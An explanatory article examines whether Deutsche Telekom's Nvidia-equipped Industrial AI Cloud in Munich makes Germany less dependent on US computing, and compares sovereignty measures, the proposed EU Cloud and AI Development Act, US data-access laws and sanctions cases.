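# Does the Munich Industrial AI Cloud make Germany less dependent on US computing? The digital sovereignty case and its limits

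## Establish what opened in Munich and what Klingbeil claimed

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) through its Industrial AI Cloud. The service runs in an underground data centre in Munich's Tucherpark. Telekom equipped the centre with chips from Nvidia, the US company that leads the world market for AI processors, and opened it on 4 February 2026. Lars Klingbeil, Germany's finance minister and vice-chancellor, said at the opening that the project strengthens digital sovereignty.

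Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network instead of owning them. A customer's data and programs sit on machines that the provider's staff maintain. The largest providers are the US companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers. Most AI work needs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Developers link thousands of GPUs to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then use GPUs to run the finished model.

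Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, a firm or a person to control the data, infrastructure, hardware and software they depend on. In a 2026 paper, Deutsche Telekom reported the view of its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, that companies need not avoid technological dependencies altogether but must be able to control them. The German and French governments' joint definition of 17 June 2026, published in the German digital ministry's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026), is more demanding. It includes hardware among the technologies that a sovereign actor can develop and control, and adds that reducing dependence should not lead to isolation. Klingbeil spoke four months before the definition appeared, so nobody can hold him to it, but its points about hardware and isolation are both relevant to a German data centre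 full of American chips.

### From the chancellor's meeting to the opening

The project became public in June 2025, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI*, Huang promised hardware, software and expertise, and agreed that Nvidia would invest with German partners in computing for local industry. Telekom, the partner for the initial project, announced a cloud for European manufacturers that would run on at least 10,000 GPUs in Germany. The government said the state would act as an "anchor customer" by pooling public bodies' demand for computing. Merz called the cooperation a possible step towards digital sovereignty, eight months before Klingbeil applied the term to the project and before anyone had installed a machine.

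Höttges and Huang presented the plan at a former gasometer in Berlin on 4 November 2025. According to heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*, Höttges spoke of "testing the waters" to see whether Telekom could compete in the market for AI data centres. Huang said a billion euros was not a huge sum for either company. Research minister Dorothee Bär asked whether the project was enough and answered, "Of course not." Telekom aimed the service at customers who care about digital sovereignty and promised them that only German jurisdiction would apply to it.

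By then the state's role was less prominent. Telekom's release *For a sovereign Germany* (Schindera) described the project as a "purely private-sector initiative", and Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said in it that the project was not a government measure. In June the government had called what Nvidia would build a "gigafactory". A companion release, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* (Schindera), distinguished the Munich project from the EU's planned AI gigafactories, much larger data centres that the EU intends to support with public money. The private financing helps to explain why a finance minister wanted to be at the opening and what he said there.

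Construction took Telekom and its partners about six months. On 4 February a humanoid robot made by the Munich company Agile Robots pressed the launch button, and Klingbeil, Höttges and the Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, gave speeches.

### The facility and the companies behind it

The building is a former data centre of the bank HypoVereinsbank. It extends more than five floors underground beside the Eisbach, a Munich stream whose water cools the machines. Telekom gutted and refitted the old rooms. Its IT subsidiary, T-Systems, brought in about 250 truckloads of equipment through narrow tunnels, according to the subsidiary's chief executive (Abolhassan (2026), in *Germanys first AI factory for manufacturing*).

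The plan was for nearly 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Some are in Nvidia's DGX B200 systems and others in servers with its RTX PRO chips. Abolhassan described more than a dozen clusters of 512 GPUs each, which customers can use to train very large models. Telekom put the total investment, including its partners' share, at about one billion euros and the computing power at up to 0.5 exaFLOPS, or half a billion billion calculations a second. heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* estimated the site's supply and cooling capacity at 15 to 20 megawatts and ranked it among the smaller AI data centres then planned in Germany.

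Accounts of the opening day differ on how much was running. Kühn wrote for Telekom in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich* that computing and storage were now available and that existing customers already took up more than a third of the capacity. A heise online reporter found that the first servers were rented out but the four machine rooms were far from complete, and reported that the final configuration would have 10,000 GPUs. Both accounts can be right, but they mean that Klingbeil was praising a facility that Telekom had opened before it was finished. In November 2026, with the first stage fully booked, Telekom announced that it would double the number of Nvidia chips, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported.

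Several companies share the work, and how they divide it matters for any claim about who controls the cloud. T-Systems is responsible for the infrastructure and the platform on top of it, which includes T Cloud, Telekom's family of cloud services. Polarise, a data-centre company, helped renovate the building and, according to heise online, also installs and operates the hardware. Kühn named Telekom as the overall operator. Most likely, Polarise looks after the physical machines while Telekom runs the service that customers buy. Nvidia supplies the GPUs and much of the software that runs on them.

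SAP, the German business software company, provides a platform on which customers can build applications, along with its own applications. Telekom and SAP sell the combination to public bodies and companies as the "Deutschland-Stack" (a stack is a set of technical layers that work together). They took the name from a federal initiative that, according to Kühn's glossary, aims to digitise government IT independently of foreign providers, but their commercial product runs on Nvidia's chips.

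Siemens provides its Simcenter software, which engineers use to test cars and machines in computer simulations before they are built. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, said in November 2025 that Siemens would also use the infrastructure. Other early customers included Agile Robots and PhysicsX, which sells AI for engineering. The research project SOOFI is using the service to train an open-source language model with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a focus on European languages.

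### What Klingbeil said

The statement that Telekom published in Klingbeil's name is mostly about investment. He began with the government's investment plan, which he said needs both public and private money. He said the government had created the conditions for the public part, and that what he had seen that day convinced him that "private investments are also picking up". He added that "technological leadership must be at the core of Germany's future business model". He called the project "an important stake for the German and European AI ecosystem", where "stake" probably means a marker driven into the ground, since Abolhassan described Germany as setting a "defining marker". Klingbeil mentioned sovereignty only in the last sentence: "Not only do innovative companies benefit from this, it also strengthens digital sovereignty."

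Klingbeil did not mention the United States, hyperscalers or foreign providers, and he did not say whether he meant Germany's sovereignty or Europe's. "Strengthens" is also a cautious word because it does not specify how much, so even a small amount of additional computing under European control might satisfy the claim.

Journalists reported the statement much as Telekom had issued it. TelecomTV's *DT opens the doors to its AI factory* reprinted nearly all of it, and Farrant's Euronews article, *Germany unveils its first AI factory in boost for European digital sovereignty*, repeated its phrases about technological leadership and sovereignty. Abolhassan, who had been at the press conference, paraphrased Klingbeil as calling the project an impressive start for private investment. The next sentence, about "our digital sovereignty", could be Klingbeil's thought or Abolhassan's own.

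Others made the stronger claim, that the centre makes Germany less dependent on American or other foreign suppliers. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, wrote in *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) that the country had launched the project "to cut its reliance on US providers of high-performance computing and data processing". This is DW's own wording, and the article does not quote Klingbeil. The day after the opening, the government's information site deutschland.de wrote, also in its own words, that the investment should make German companies less dependent on "international providers" (*Quantum leap in German AI* (2026)). Farrant also mentioned reliance on foreign providers, but as something the EU as a whole wants to reduce.

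Of the people Telekom quoted at the opening, Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, came closest to giving a reason. He said that technological sovereignty benefits because companies "can rely on a European provider". The Bavarian digital minister, Fabian Mehring, made a regional version of the claim in Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gigantische KI-Fabrik eröffnet in München* (2026), saying that companies in Bavaria could develop their AI "sovereignly" and that Munich showed how.

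Klingbeil's remarks on other occasions make it plausible that he would accept the stronger claim. At a press conference on 26 May 2026 he said that he did not want Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel to decide the future of digitalisation, and added, "I want us to have strong European players" (Daily Sabah, *Germany urges Europe to take 'offensive' approach on AI regulation*, 2026). But he was talking about regulation, in answer to a question about a papal encyclical on AI. In September 2025 he said that "buying European" can be right for critical components, and gave modern semiconductors as an example (Wettengel, *German finance minister calls for 'buy European' approach in clean tech*, 2025). That remark is harder to reconcile with the Munich project, because the most important semiconductors in the Tucherpark come from Nvidia.

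### The argument that the claim needs

Klingbeil stated a conclusion and left out the reasoning. A reader who wants to test it has to supply the steps, and the version that best fits the occasion, and the way DW and deutschland.de described the project, runs like this:

1. Germany's reliance on US providers of computing is a risk.
2. The Industrial AI Cloud offers a substitute for their services, under European control.
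3. Customers will use it instead of a US provider.
4. Therefore Germany's reliance on US providers falls.

The association of German chambers of commerce (DIHK) wrote in *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that most businesses in the country are highly dependent on providers from outside the EU in key digital areas. This dependence is a risk only if a supplier, or a government with power over it, could do serious harm by reading a customer's data or withdrawing the service, and the customer could not quickly switch to another supplier.

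Telekom has emphasized European control most. It says that the data never leave Germany, that European employees administer them and that no foreign jurisdiction applies. Telekom is selling the product, so these claims about location, staff and law need checking. They also don't address who controls the supply of chips.

Whether the Industrial AI Cloud can replace a US service depends on what the customer was buying. Abolhassan listed three options: renting bare GPUs, renting them with pretrained models, or paying Telekom to manage the whole application. This is a real alternative for a manufacturer that trains its own models on GPUs rented from Amazon, but one that depends on the United States mainly for Microsoft's office software would remain about as dependent as before.

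An available substitute reduces reliance on US providers only if customers use it "instead" of one, and this step is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a robotics company rents 500 GPUs in Munich. Reliance falls if the company moves work there from a US hyperscaler. It also falls, compared with what would have happened, if the work is new and would otherwise have gone to a hyperscaler. But if the company would otherwise have bought its own servers, used another European provider or dropped the project, Telekom gains a customer without taking one from a US provider. A figure such as "a third of capacity in use" combines all of these cases, so it doesn't show how much of that use replaces a US provider.

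SOOFI is a more informative case because the customer had a choice. Telekom won that contract in an international tender, according to Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association. Bienert did not name the losing bidders, so it is unclear whether a US company was among them. Existing customers of the hyperscalers also face lock-in, which means that changing supplier costs so much that a customer stays with the present one. In figures from the German digital association Bitkom that Deutsche Telekom cited, 59 per cent of companies named lock-in as the biggest obstacle to changing cloud provider.

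### Less reliance on US clouds, or on US technology

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that Germany relies less on US *cloud providers*, not that it relies less on US *technology*. The term "digital sovereignty" is broad enough to obscure the difference.

A customer can become less dependent on the hyperscalers without becoming less dependent on American hardware. A manufacturer that moves from Amazon to the Munich cloud, for example, contracts with a German company and keeps its data in a German data centre. If it rented Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, it still needs Nvidia as much as before. If it used Amazon's own AI chips, the move ends its dependence on Amazon but creates a new one on Nvidia.

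Telekom's managers have described the mixture differently. Abolhassan advertised an AI stack "Made in Germany" and counted hardware among its layers, in the same article in which he praised the Nvidia chips. Höttges was more exact in November 2025, when he said that the data would stay in Germany and that the technology would come from Germany and the US, according to *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom to build €1-billion AI data centre in Munich* (2025), a dpa report in ARY News. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, openly welcomed the American part at the Berlin presentation and argued that Germany would build its own abilities through partnerships with leading technology companies rather than isolation. On that view, a US chip supplier is compatible with growing sovereignty, at least for a time. Someone who counts control of hardware as part of sovereignty, as the German and French governments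 later did, will want to know how the partnership leads to such control.

On 5 February, the government's own site, deutschland.de, was already asking how independent the centre really makes Germany. Its article, under the headline about a quantum leap, pointed out that Nvidia supplies the hardware and in turn depends on raw materials from China. The article still called the facility a milestone, but did not answer the question.

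## Choose a measure of digital sovereignty

How independent a data centre makes a country depends on what one measures. Researchers often start with the layers of a computing service. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three: how much AI computing is located in the country, where the data centres' owners come from, and where the makers of the AI chips come from. A data centre can therefore be on a country's own territory but have a foreign owner or use foreign chips.

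The researchers examined nine public cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, linked data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the equipment to train AI models. Most countries therefore fail at the first layer. Where a country does have AI computing at home, the argument is about the other two layers.

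The layers matter because they give different governments power over the same machines. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Germany has authority over a data centre in Germany whoever runs it. If a US company runs it, the US government can also give that company orders, for example under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that providers control. A government can also restrict the export of chips that its companies design. Export controls work mainly before delivery, whereas an order to the company running the data centre can affect machines already in use.

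### The same data centres, measured three ways

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They took their data from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports that the searches led to, and checked the entries by hand. Where Perplexity gave no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases.

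The projects, some running and some only planned, were in 123 countries and represented 360 billion dollars of investment. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| What one counts | All projects, by value | AI projects, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Located outside the US | 100% (by design) | 100% (by design) |
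| Operated by a US company | 48% | 56% |
| US company in any role (operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier) | 68% | 93% |
| US-designed GPUs | not reported | every project whose GPUs are known |

If we measure sovereignty by territory, none of these projects depends on the United States. If we measure it by operator, projects that account for about half of the money do. If we measure it by chip, every AI project with known GPUs does.

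The shares also depend on whether projects are counted by number or by value. US companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects by number, but they tend to run the expensive ones. Companies from the host country operated 10 per cent of projects, accounting for 11 per cent of total value. For AI projects, their share of the value was 19 per cent.

These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. The US share of the rest was about 75 per cent, so the overall figure of 48 per cent may be too low. Their figure of 53 per cent for foreign operators seems slightly too high because it includes Chinese companies working inside China. Without those companies, it is about 49 per cent.

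The sample is also biased toward projects that governments and companies advertised as sovereign, because a search for "sovereign compute projects" finds those. Sensitive or Chinese projects are hard to find at all. Investment is only a proxy for computing capacity, because building in an expensive country costs more without adding capacity. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Munich project was announced, and the shares are worldwide, so they don't show Germany's position.

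The study also cannot show how much control a government has. Richardson and colleagues describe a US operator as a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis on which the US government could claim authority. Whether it could then get the data or stop the machines depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and international agreements. They combined their 48 per cent with another firm's estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that the US government might have a claim on about 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This figure covers only possible legal reach, and it assumes that their sample resembles the rest of the world.

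### The Commission's scale for its own purchases

A yes or no at each layer is a crude measure of sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. Official definitions tend not to specify a point on this range. The EU's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" that remains open to global networks (quoted in European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). This definition does not help an official choose between two cloud providers.

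The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed something more exact when it bought cloud services for the EU's own institutions. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), dated 20 October 2025, contains two ways of grading a service. One is a level from 0 to 4, called a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL):

- SEAL-0: companies or governments outside the EU have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
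- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies, but the EU can do little to enforce it.
- SEAL-2: the EU can enforce its law, but important dependencies on non-EU suppliers remain.
- SEAL-3: non-EU parties have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical dependency on anyone outside it.

The other is a score out of 100, based on evaluators' grades for a service in eight categories. In each category, they divide the provider's points by the maximum and multiply the result by a weight. Supply chain has the largest weight, 20 per cent. Strategic, operational and technology sovereignty count for 15 per cent each, the legal, data and security categories for 10 per cent each, and environmental sustainability for 5 per cent. The European Commission said it gave law and security low weights because its tender rules already contained safeguards in those areas.

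A service can have a high score but a low SEAL. If it earned full marks in seven categories and none for its supply chain, it would still score 80. Its SEAL, however, is the lowest level it reaches in any category, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. Bidders in the Commission's tender had to reach at least SEAL-2, and evaluators used the score only to compare those that did.

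Two of the categories cover hardware. Under supply chain, evaluators consider where manufacturers make and assemble the equipment, who controls the firmware (the code built into the hardware) and how far the provider relies on non-EU vendors. Under technology, they consider how independent the EU is in processors, AI chips and related software.

For SEAL-2, a provider must document most of its supply chain and allow audits of critical suppliers. For SEAL-3, most of the services must come from EU designers, and under the legal category member states must have no exposure to foreign export controls. It is debatable whether a cloud that runs on US-designed chips could meet that last condition. SEAL-4 rules out any dependence on non-EU suppliers.

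After the tender, the European Commission conceded that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant", because the EU depends on others for chips and hardware. It suggested relaxing the level, at least for a time, so that buyers could distinguish better between providers. This is reasonable for buyers, who have to choose something, but the scale would no longer show how far Europe is from full independence.

### Four levels in the proposed EU law

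On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would introduce a different scale for public bodies throughout the EU. The scale has four "Union assurance levels", which do not match the SEAL levels with the same numbers. The criteria are in an annex to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
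|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider under non-EU control | Allowed | Allowed if it can show that its owner or a foreign government cannot read customer data or disrupt the service | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved the controlling country | Excluded |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens, in the EU | EU citizens, in the EU |
| Non-EU software | No rule on origin | Full list of components, blocks on remote interference, code audits, a plan for replacing the vendor | As level 2 | No non-EU control over how the software develops |
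| Cybersecurity certificate | Current standards suffice | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Maker of the hardware | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Proof | Provider's own assessment | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |

At every level, the provider must have an establishment and keep its infrastructure in the EU. Customer data must stay there too, although at the lower levels a public body can require otherwise. An EU subsidiary of an American company can meet these conditions. It would also have to guarantee that no law in the parent company's country makes it report software flaws to the authorities there before anyone is known to have exploited them.

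The annex begins by excluding hardware from the criteria. Auditors would still check that the servers are in the EU, because the Commission counts hardware among the "assets" whose location matters, but they would not check who designed or made the chips. Two clouds that differed only in whether their chips were European or American would get the same level under CADA but different scores under the October 2025 framework. However, the code that a chip maker supplies with its processors is software, so it appears to fall under the software rules.

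Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* misses this exclusion. It describes the top tier as effectively requiring EU-made hardware, which the annex contradicts.

Hardware does appear elsewhere in the European Commission's proposal. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give some credit for components from EU designers or manufacturers. The Commission suggests capping the credit for all such "European added value" at 15 points out of 120, and the credit must not decide who wins the contract. Using European chips is also one of the grounds on which a new data centre can qualify as a "strategic project". For the wider supply chain, the Commission refers to its planned revisions of the Cybersecurity Act and the Chips Act. The German and French governments' joint definition, by contrast,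 includes hardware.

#### Who would have to use which level

Each government would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law taking effect and at least every two years after that. The government would identify which public activities help preserve public order, both in defence, justice, policing, border management and national security and in critical sectors such as energy and health. It would assign each of these activities level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how sensitive the data are and how much damage foreign access or an interruption could do. Bodies that then had to change provider would get at most 12 months to do so. Public bodies that carry out none of these activities would use level 1.

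A public body could still buy an unrecognised service if no recognised service was suitable, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

Private companies would have no such duty. Firms in highly critical sectors may make a similar assessment, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so. For an ordinary manufacturer, a CADA level would serve only as information about a provider, although the Commission expects regulated industries to copy public buyers' requirements.

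#### Where the bill stands

CADA is not yet law. Under the ordinary procedure, Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers have an equal say, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Parliament had presented a report on CADA by 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the proposal as legislation in progress.

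The levels may well change before the act is adopted. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expected them to be one of the main points of dispute between Parliament and Council. The rules would apply only a year after entry into force, and the Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months. No provider can hold a CADA level today, so any level assigned to a cloud now is a forecast.

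### Too weak, or too hard on foreigners

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and the legal scholar Kristina Irion (2026) argue that the proposed law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. Three non-EU hyperscalers currently control over 70 per cent of European cloud business, according to the Commission.

Their case rests largely on which activities and providers would fall under each level. They estimate that about 70 per cent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, which a foreign-controlled provider can reach by assessing itself. Level 2 could still include the "sovereign cloud" packages that US hyperscalers sell, and level 3 could be opened to providers from countries that the Commission approves later. They fear that bodies outside the public-order category might be unable to demand more than level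 1. The draft requires such bodies to use services recognised at level 1 but does not specify whether they may ask for more. They also object that it makes little sense to assess software without the hardware it depends on.

The Commission answers some of this in its explanatory text. It argues that the levels are proportionate because most public services do not need the highest protection, and level 1 gives the whole public sector a minimum that it lacks today. The opening at level 3 is narrow on paper. An approved country must be unable to force a provider to interrupt its service or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise, and it must open its own market to European clouds. The United States would struggle to meet those conditions as they stand. But the Commission would decide whether a country meets them, and Warso and Irion worry that it would be exposed to geopolitical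 pressure.

The critics have a stronger point on level 2. The Commission itself writes in the proposal that the tailored versions cloud companies have launched "do not address the core sovereignty issues", such as the reach of foreign laws. Yet a US-controlled provider could still pass if an auditor accepted that its measures prevent foreign access and disruption, so the value of level 2 will depend on what auditors accept as prevention.

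The opposite complaint comes mostly from outside the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that these critics worry about access to the European market and regard the proposal as discriminatory. The Commission replies that the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. The law firm Hogan Lovells supports part of this defence in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, describing the approach as based on risk rather than on excluding non-EU providers.

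That description fits levels 1 and 2, but it fits level 3 less well and level 4 not at all, since a foreign-controlled company cannot qualify for level 4 however good its safeguards are. The dispute is about whether foreign ownership is itself a risk. People who think a parent company will in the end obey its own government will accept the exclusion, while those who think encryption and legal separation can prevent this will see it as protectionism. The amount of business at stake is probably limited. Grosswald, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the most critical tier at roughly 1 per cent of the public procurement market. If Warso and Irion are right about the 70 per cent, most public-sector activity would remain open to American providers, which would weaken the charge of discrimination and strengthen their own charge.

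### A checklist for judging a cloud

Klingbeil said that the Munich project "strengthens" sovereignty, so the fairest test is to compare each layer before and after the project and report the results separately. An average would hide dependence on one chip supplier behind good marks for data protection. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so nearly all AI clouds would fail if judged only by their worst layer. That would obscure real differences in who can read the data. CADA's criteria are useful for judging the operator, but they need to be supplemented with the October 2025 framework's points on chips.

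1. **Location.** Where are the machines, the backups and the data about how customers use the service?
2. **Control of the company.** Who ultimately owns the operator and its subcontractors, and which governments can give them orders?
3. **Access.** Who has administrator rights, where do those people work, and does only the customer hold the encryption keys?
4. **Chips and code.** Who designs the chips, who writes the firmware and drivers, and how long could the service run without updates or spare parts?
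5. **Exit.** How long would a customer need to move to another provider, and would its software run on another maker's chips?
6. **Proof.** Has an independent auditor checked the answers, or do they come from the seller?
7. **Comparison.** What would the customer have used otherwise, and on which of these points is the new service better?

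## Check who can read the data or stop the service

Of the points on that checklist, a German operator should matter most for which governments can give the operator orders and who can access the data. A government with power over a cloud company can make it hand over a customer's files or stop serving the customer. The Munich project protects customers' files from such orders better than it protects their access to the service.

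### How US authorities obtain data held in Europe

Legal scholars at the University of Cologne described the US rules in an opinion for the German interior ministry. The opinion became public through a freedom of information request, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

In criminal cases, US investigators use the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that the CLOUD Act amended in 2018. It applies to companies that carry electronic communications or offer storage and computing to the public, including cloud providers. Investigators generally need a judge's order to see the contents of files. For a warrant, they must show probable cause, which is good reason to think that the data contain evidence of a crime. Under the CLOUD Act, the provider must comply wherever it stores the data, if the data are in its "possession, custody, or control".

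Congress added this rule because of a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. The FBI wanted Microsoft to hand them over, but Microsoft said that its Irish subsidiary held them and that they were beyond the reach of American courts. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed it.

The key question is whether a company has "control" of the data. Some US courts ask whether it has a legal right to obtain them, others whether it can obtain them in practice. In 1959 an appeals court held that if a bank officer could have a branch's records sent to head office for any business purpose, the bank had enough control to give them to the government. The Cologne scholars conclude that a US parent company normally controls its German subsidiary's data, because it can tell the subsidiary to send them. Neither the subsidiary's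 German legal form nor the location of its servers changes that.

German or EU law may forbid the transfer. The CLOUD Act lets providers object to a warrant that would make them break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. When the scholars wrote, Britain and Australia had one and the EU did not. Even without an agreement, a US court can weigh the two countries' interests. In a 1968 case, a bank objected that complying would make it liable to its customer in Germany. The court weighed those interests and ordered the bank to comply, because it faced only a civil claim in Germany, not a criminal penalty.

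Intelligence agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the data of non-Americans who are probably outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence first certify, for up to a year, the kinds of information that the agencies may collect. A special court reviews the certificate in secret. The two officials can then direct a provider to hand over data without asking a judge about each target. The permitted subjects include anything related to the conduct of US foreign affairs, which is a very broad category.

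In 2022 the operator of a data centre for cloud services challenged such a directive, and the special court agreed that the law did not cover it. In 2024 Congress broadened the law to cover any service provider with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications. For servers outside the United States, the test is again whether a US company controls them. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress had extended it three times before, and on 13 May Philippe Latombe, the chairman of a French parliamentary inquiry, said that Congress was debating the law again (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026)).

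Encryption offers only partial protection. A provider that stores only encrypted files and has no key probably does not "control" their contents. The Cologne scholars nevertheless doubt that providers can safely rely on this, because US courts can punish a company that makes itself unable to preserve evidence it should have expected to need. Encryption is also harder to maintain for AI, because the processors normally have to work on decrypted data. "Confidential computing", in which the data are readable only inside the processor, reduces the exposure. At the French hearing, the representatives of Microsoft and Amazon recommended tools of this kind, but neither could say what share of customers keep their own keys.

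### What Microsoft could not guarantee

On 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked him to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's approval, and he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. The question concerned data from the central purchasing body that serves schools, town halls and local administrations, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Carniaux was describing a legal limit and did not say that Microsoft had handed over any such data.

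Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale under oath on 13 May 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that it had one case involving a private company in the past three years. She said Microsoft contests every request in court. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked several times whether the company would be legally obliged to comply if it lost, but de Bilbao did not answer yes or no. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said more plainly that his company obeys judges in every country where it does business, including the United States.

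These numbers come from the providers themselves, and secrecy rules limit what they can publish. Google, for instance, can report its section 702 requests only as a range, such as 0 to 500. Even so, the US government is probably unlikely to obtain a German manufacturer's files this way. But a customer that chooses a US operator accepts that an American judge would make the final decision if the government did want them.

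### How sanctions can cut off a customer

The US government can use sanctions to stop a service without requesting any data. Once it puts a person or organisation on a sanctions list, American companies need a Treasury licence to do business with them, which includes providing email or cloud services. A US provider that continues without a licence risks penalties in the US, regardless of its contract with the customer.

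In the best-known case, President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).

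Both statements can be true. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* distinguishes between Khan's account, which was disconnected, and the court's service, which continued. It is less clear who decided to disconnect him. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccurate statement about its dealings with the court. The company said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and that the court decided who had access. If that is right, Microsoft did not act alone, but a US sanction still led to the chief prosecutor of an international court in the Netherlands losing his mailbox.

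Google's position is clearer. Latombe asked at the Assemblée nationale whether Guillou, an ICC judge who is also under sanctions, could open a Gmail account as a private person. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not.

*US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court on 9 October 2026 and gave it a six-month ultimatum. On the same day, the Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets US firms keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), in which the Russian state agency Sputnik summarises a Dutch newspaper. Two weeks earlier, *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), in the Russian daily Ведомости, had reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. The two reports are hard to reconcile,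 and neither is strong evidence. If Sputnik's account of the licence is right, the court has its software by permission of the government trying to pressure it.

The court may be a special case, since few cloud customers investigate US allies. But Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), suggests that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot".

A European provider can withdraw too. The Russian trade site CNews reports in *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that sells cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions. If the report is right, it is a problem for the Munich project, because a local company did what customers fear an American one would do. A European firm may worry that Washington will sanction it too, or that its American suppliers and banks will stop doing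 business with it.

The hyperscalers have tried to reassure European customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest "vigorously" any order to halt its European cloud operations, and to arrange for services to continue if it seemed to be losing the challenge (Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in Germany. The cloud has European staff and its own copy of the source code, and Amazon must by contract give 12 months' notice before ending a service.

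These arrangements are meant for a general cut-off, in which the US government orders US firms to stop serving Europe. Whether they would help a single customer under sanctions is less clear. Latombe asked Amazon's Arnaud David whether Guillou could use the company's cloud, and David said he could not answer because Amazon's cloud customers are mainly companies.

### Who runs the Munich service

Telekom promises storage in Germany, European staff, exclusively German jurisdiction and services that run in Germany at every level, heise online reported. It is easy to check where the machines are, but harder to check who can log in to them and from where. Schindera wrote in Telekom's announcement that the data centre meets "the highest security and quality standards", but named no certificate or outside auditor. A customer who wants proof would have to ask Telekom for the audit reports and check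 that they cover the Munich service, not just the company in general.

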